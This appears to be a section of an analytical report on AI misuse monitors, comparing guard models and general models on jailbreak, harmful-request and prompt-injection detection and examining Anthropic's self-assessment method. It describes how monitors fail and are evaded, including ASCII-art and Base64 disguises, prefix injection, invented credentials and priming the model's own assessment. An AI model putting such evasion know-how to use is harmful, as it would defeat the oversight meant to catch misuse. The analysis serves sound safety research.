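The version of NeMo in the test was a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt, which also complicates the contrast between specialized and general systems. GPT-4 had a simpler prompt and caught about as many direct requests, with far fewer false alarms. This fits the idea that the underlying model matters more than the prompt around it, but one pair of systems with different prompts can't establish that. GPT-4 had also helped sort the test prompts before people reviewed them, and the researchers kept a separate evaluation set to limit any advantage this gave it.

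LLM Guard is the clearest example of a pattern filter. It caught four in five jailbreaks but almost no direct harmful requests, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak wording. Mariaccia and colleagues found that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard also failed on simple transformations such as Base64 and raised many false alarms, especially on harmless requests in jailbreak form. The very low false-alarm rates in the table presumably cover only harmless prompts in ordinary wording.

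General models have a different weakness. When asked only whether something is harmful, they apply their own standard of harm. In the benchmark's category of requests for expert advice, GPT-4 flagged 30.0% of the prompts and DeepSeek V3 only 3.3%. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which did worse than every general model on direct requests overall, flagged 46.7%. The general models could surely interpret these requests, but their standard differed from the benchmark's, under which a monitor should flag them. A more precise instruction might have changed their answers.

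### Content moderation and jailbreak detection

BELLS tested some products on tasks they weren't built for, such as using a jailbreak detector to recognize plain requests for malware. Its follow-up, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested each specialized system only on its main task. It compared 33 systems from 17 developers on accuracy, speed and cost.

General models lost their advantage on content moderation, which here means recognizing undisguised harmful requests and answers. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The best general model on this task, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Specialized systems were also typically about five times faster.

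The prompts were easy, however, because Waibl and colleagues kept only those that were unambiguously harmful or harmless. Qwen3Guard's result is therefore compatible with its sharp drop on Young's new prompts, many of which presented a request as part of legitimate work. A small model trained on a fixed set of content categories can apparently apply them as well as a much larger model when the request is plain.

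For jailbreak detection, the researchers disguised harmful and harmless requests with 13 techniques and added prompts from three outside sources. They counted a harmless request as harmless even when it was disguised. In the cake example, a good monitor would flag the retired baker who asks for lemon cake and allow the one who asks for bread.

Few of the dedicated detectors could distinguish the attacks from the harmless prompts. Their median false positive rate was 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks, more than any other system, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. General models had a higher median detection rate than dedicated detectors on three of the four datasets.

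The size of the false-alarm rates is uncertain because the harmless prompts in one of the four datasets were all versions of a single sentence. Prompt Guard 2's average exceeds 25% only because of that dataset. But the direction of the result agrees with Ming and colleagues' finding that Sangfor's guard blocked two thirds of harmless role play.

The specialized systems in this comparison were five detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injection, while the general models were asked about harm. The comparison is therefore at least as much between sorting by pattern and sorting by content as between small and large models, and it doesn't show that specialized training is worse than general ability. Running Qwen3Guard and the other content guards on the jailbreaks would have been the natural way to test whether a small model that classifies by content can also detect disguised harmful content, but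 the researchers did not do this.

### What greater capability improved

If the parity argument is right, a more capable monitor should miss fewer jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of general models, each matching an older or smaller model with a newer or larger one from the same family. The newer or larger model usually raised fewer false alarms but seldom caught more attacks. The table shows three of the pairs, with Lakera Guard for comparison. The last column subtracts false alarms from detections, as a rough measure of how well each system separates attacks from harmless prompts.

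| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% | 51.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 63.3 |
| Ministral 3B | 74.4% | 29.3% | 45.1 |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 73.9 |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 13.4 |

The researchers summarize this as greater capability reducing false alarms but not misses. That is accurate but understates the improvement in two of the pairs. Ministral 14B caught fewer attacks than Ministral 3B because it flagged less of everything, but it was better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A developer could use some of that advantage to catch more attacks by giving the larger model a stricter instruction. GPT-5.4, however, was more lenient than GPT-5.2 without being any better at telling harmful and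 harmless prompts apart.

Size did help detection in one model family, gpt-oss. The 120-billion-parameter model caught 88.2% of jailbreaks and the 20-billion-parameter model caught 67.3%, though the larger model also raised more false alarms. Detection rates for models from Anthropic and Mistral were 13 to 16 percentage points lower than for OpenAI's, so a developer can't choose a monitor by general capability.

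One technique in the benchmark does look like a failure of parity. In ASCII art, the attacker draws the letters of a word out of typed characters, which a person can read as a word but a language model receives as rows of slashes and dashes. The median general model caught 10.1% of these prompts, compared with 43.1% for the median specialized detector. The two specialized detectors that did well also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art, because they had learned to recognize ASCII art but couldn't read the words in it.

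The ASCII art attacks that fall into this gap do little harm unless the chat model behind the monitor can read them, and the benchmark did not test whether it can. The gap would become serious if a company upgraded its chat model to one that reads ASCII art well and kept the old monitor.

The jailbreak results come from a single run. The researchers did not check whether each prompt would have worked on a real chat model, so some of the missed attacks may have been harmless failures. The benchmark also lacks multi-turn conversations and the attacks that matter most in practice, those that an attacker has refined against the monitor.

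Speed and cost are also drawbacks of general models. Their median response time was 37 times that of the dedicated detectors, and closed models from the leading companies cost roughly 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. A developer might therefore use a general model only for conversations that a faster system has already flagged, as in Anthropic's two-stage cascade.

### Prompt injection

General models did worse at detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input, such as a web page it will read. No general model caught more than 69.2% of injections, while two dedicated detectors, PIGuard and Lakera Guard, caught 92.1% and 95.6%. PIGuard flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, and Lakera Guard flagged 14.4%.

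This is probably because the researchers asked the general models about harm. Suppose the cake-refusing model reads a baking website with a hidden line telling it to recommend one brand of flour. The recommendation is harmless, so a monitor that sorts by content should let the line through. The problem is that the website contains an instruction where there should only be information, which a detector that sorts by pattern can learn to notice. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that prompting the general models to look for injection might narrow the gap. Both sets of test prompts had also been public for some time, so the detectors may have been trained on similar ones.

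### A benchmark that favored its own relatives

General models can also take shortcuts. In the first run of BELLS-O, the small Ministral 3B scored about 97% on content moderation, far ahead of much larger models. The researchers suspected a shortcut because an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic test prompts, and Ministral comes from the same company. After a model from another family paraphrased those prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially.

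Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts were synthetic, so a three-point drop means Ministral no longer detected roughly 9% of the prompts the researchers had changed. Its detection of those prompts had apparently depended on something in the style of a related model. Tests of monitors often use synthetic attack data, and a company that generates test prompts with one of its own models and checks them with another could overestimate its monitor in the same way.

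### Examples and taxonomies in the prompt

A general model can serve as a monitor without retraining, but its developer still has to decide what to put in its prompt, such as a few labeled examples. In *STACK* (2025), researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI found that a classifier prompted with such examples outperformed the guard model ShieldGemma across three kinds of attack and two sets of harmful requests. They also built a layered pipeline around the classifier and broke it with an attack designed for that pipeline.

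Another option is to give the monitor a list of jailbreak techniques. This would be a new use for pattern-level categories, since a capable model might use the list as background knowledge, while a filter would apply it as a set of rules. *Guarding the Guardrails* reports a test of this approach at Sapienza University of Rome, using the seven-family taxonomy that researchers there had developed.

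The 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, came from 48 master's students who each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. The researchers labeled the techniques in each conversation by hand. For the detection test, they kept 91 in which the attack had succeeded. They left out attempts to extract or override the model's own instructions, because it was a matter of opinion whether those users had malicious intent. GPT-5 then read the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign".

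GPT-5 detected 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. It detected 13 attacks only with the taxonomy and two only without it, and it missed 18 both times. If the taxonomy had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than one time in 100, so the taxonomy almost certainly changed GPT-5's verdicts.

It is much less certain that the list made GPT-5 a better judge. All 91 conversations were attacks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The taxonomy's techniques include urgency, emotional appeals, writing in capital letters and mentioning academic research. Many honest users do these things too. For example, a student who writes in capitals that an essay on poisons is due tomorrow has used three of the techniques. A model given the list may become more likely to flag these users.

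In a second task, the researchers asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in each conversation and measured the share of the correct labels it found. For the seven broad families, this share rose only from 22% to 26% when GPT-5 had the taxonomy. This hints that the taxonomy did not improve detection by teaching GPT-5 to recognize techniques, since a larger increase would then be expected. The two tasks differ, though, because in the second GPT-5 also saw the chat model's replies and had to pick out the techniques likely to succeed in the next turn.

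The test also can't show whether a taxonomy helps against new kinds of attack, because the researchers refined their categories using patterns they saw in the students' conversations and then tested the categories on some of those conversations. A better experiment would leave one family of techniques off the list, test on conversations that use it, and include harmless conversations that use the listed techniques.

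### A model that assesses its own conversations

Using a second large model to read every conversation is expensive. Anthropic avoids most of the cost by asking the model that held the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe the method, which the company has used since June 2026:

1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation.
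3. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It adds a one-sentence explanation.

The method takes little extra computation because the system still has the results of processing the conversation in memory, so Claude only has to read the instruction and write a few more words. A separate model would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, puts the extra computation at less than 2% and reports that the assessment stays hidden from the user and out of the rest of the conversation.

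Self-assessment also gives the company a monitor as capable as the chat model without extra effort, because the two are the same model. A probe also benefits from whatever the chat model has decoded, but self-assessment can use everything the model can work out and put into words.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted as a classifier, had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier had rated high priority.

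These figures measure agreement with another model, not the share of all harmful conversations that Claude catches. A jailbreak that fools both the classifier and Claude doesn't count as a miss, and wrongly flagging a chemistry student counts as a success if both do it. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained Claude to write the assessments by imitating those of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that Claude inherits any blind spots that model has. If Mythos Preview was also the classifier in the test, the test could not reveal those blind spots.

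The results also combine very different conversations. The assessment records whether Claude refused, so the flagged conversations presumably include many in which it did. Those should be the easiest to assess, because Claude has already recognized the problem. Conversations in which a jailbreak worked are the hard cases, and they could be a small part of the total.

A false-positive rate of 1% is high for a system that reads every conversation. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 100 conversations in every 100,000. Self-assessment would find 78 of them and flag about 999 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the classifier's. Anthropic can tolerate this because a flag doesn't block anyone. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by organization every night and sends Anthropic's safety team the accounts with several serious flags in a day. Grouping could also expose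 some users who spread a harmful project over many conversations, but each conversation would have to look suspicious enough to be flagged.

Zhang and colleagues write that the assessments improve as the models do. 凤凰网 reports that, in a test of four model sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, with false positives again at 1%. Waibl and colleagues found a much smaller effect on detection. The difference may come partly from the measure, since holding false positives constant turns any improvement in judgment into extra detections. Anthropic had also trained its models for the task, while the general models in BELLS-O had only an instruction.

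The same article describes a test in which Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data. Detection in the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. A content classifier would normally be expected to fail on content left out of its training. But a large model has already learned what fraud is, so this training may only have to teach it to flag fraud.

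### When an attack misleads both

The main objection to self-assessment is that a prompt that persuaded Claude to answer may also persuade it that nothing was wrong. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that small moderation models reason less well but are not influenced by the persona or story that persuaded the chat model. Asking the same model to review the exchange assumes that brief reflection will free it from the attacker's framing.

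The size of the risk depends on how often the two mistakes occur together:

chance that an attack goes unnoticed = (chance it misleads the model) × (chance the monitor then misses it)

If an attack works on the chat model 10% of the time and a monitor misses 20% of the successful attempts, 2% of all attempts succeed unnoticed. If the monitor instead misses 80% of them because it makes the same mistake as the model, the figure is 8%, even if the monitor is excellent on other conversations. A monitor with a high average detection rate can therefore still miss most of the attacks that work.

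How often the mistakes coincide probably depends on why the attack worked. Prefix injection works by dictating how the answer begins, and the assessment is a new answer without that opening. Mariaccia and colleagues found that general models often answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with up to 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large with more than half. Competing objectives could explain this, since a request for a verdict puts less pressure on the model to be helpful. The finding is encouraging for self-assessment, but the models in that study judged each prompt in a fresh conversation that didn't include their own compliant answer.

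A lie that convinces a model during a conversation is also more likely to mislead it when it assesses that conversation. If the lemon cake recipe were forbidden to everyone except licensed bakers, a user might invent a license. If Claude believed the user, it would supply the recipe and then report a legitimate conversation with a baker. An attacker who knows about the self-assessment could also tell the model in advance how to describe the conversation.

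The best available evidence is a test in which Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened. 凤凰网 reports that the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded still did. The article attributes this to feedback, because an attacker who sees a block can reword the request until one gets through. That explanation supports Anthropic's decision to run the assessments in the background, where they give attackers no feedback. But the result doesn't show how many of the remaining attacks had misled Claude's judgment from the start, and secrecy would not help against those.

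A separate monitor can be vulnerable to the same attacks as the model it monitors. In the bomb-making study by Wang, Hughes and colleagues, an attack misled GPT-4o even though it was serving as a separate classifier. An attacker can try to influence any monitor that reads text the attacker controls. An output classifier that never sees the prompt is better protected from persuasion, but Anthropic gave up some of that protection when it adopted exchange classifiers to catch disguised answers.

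O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with controls that the model can't bypass through what it says. Anthropic already uses self-assessment as an additional layer. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped the company improve its other classifiers. Those discoveries show that self-assessment and the other methods make different mistakes at least some of the time.
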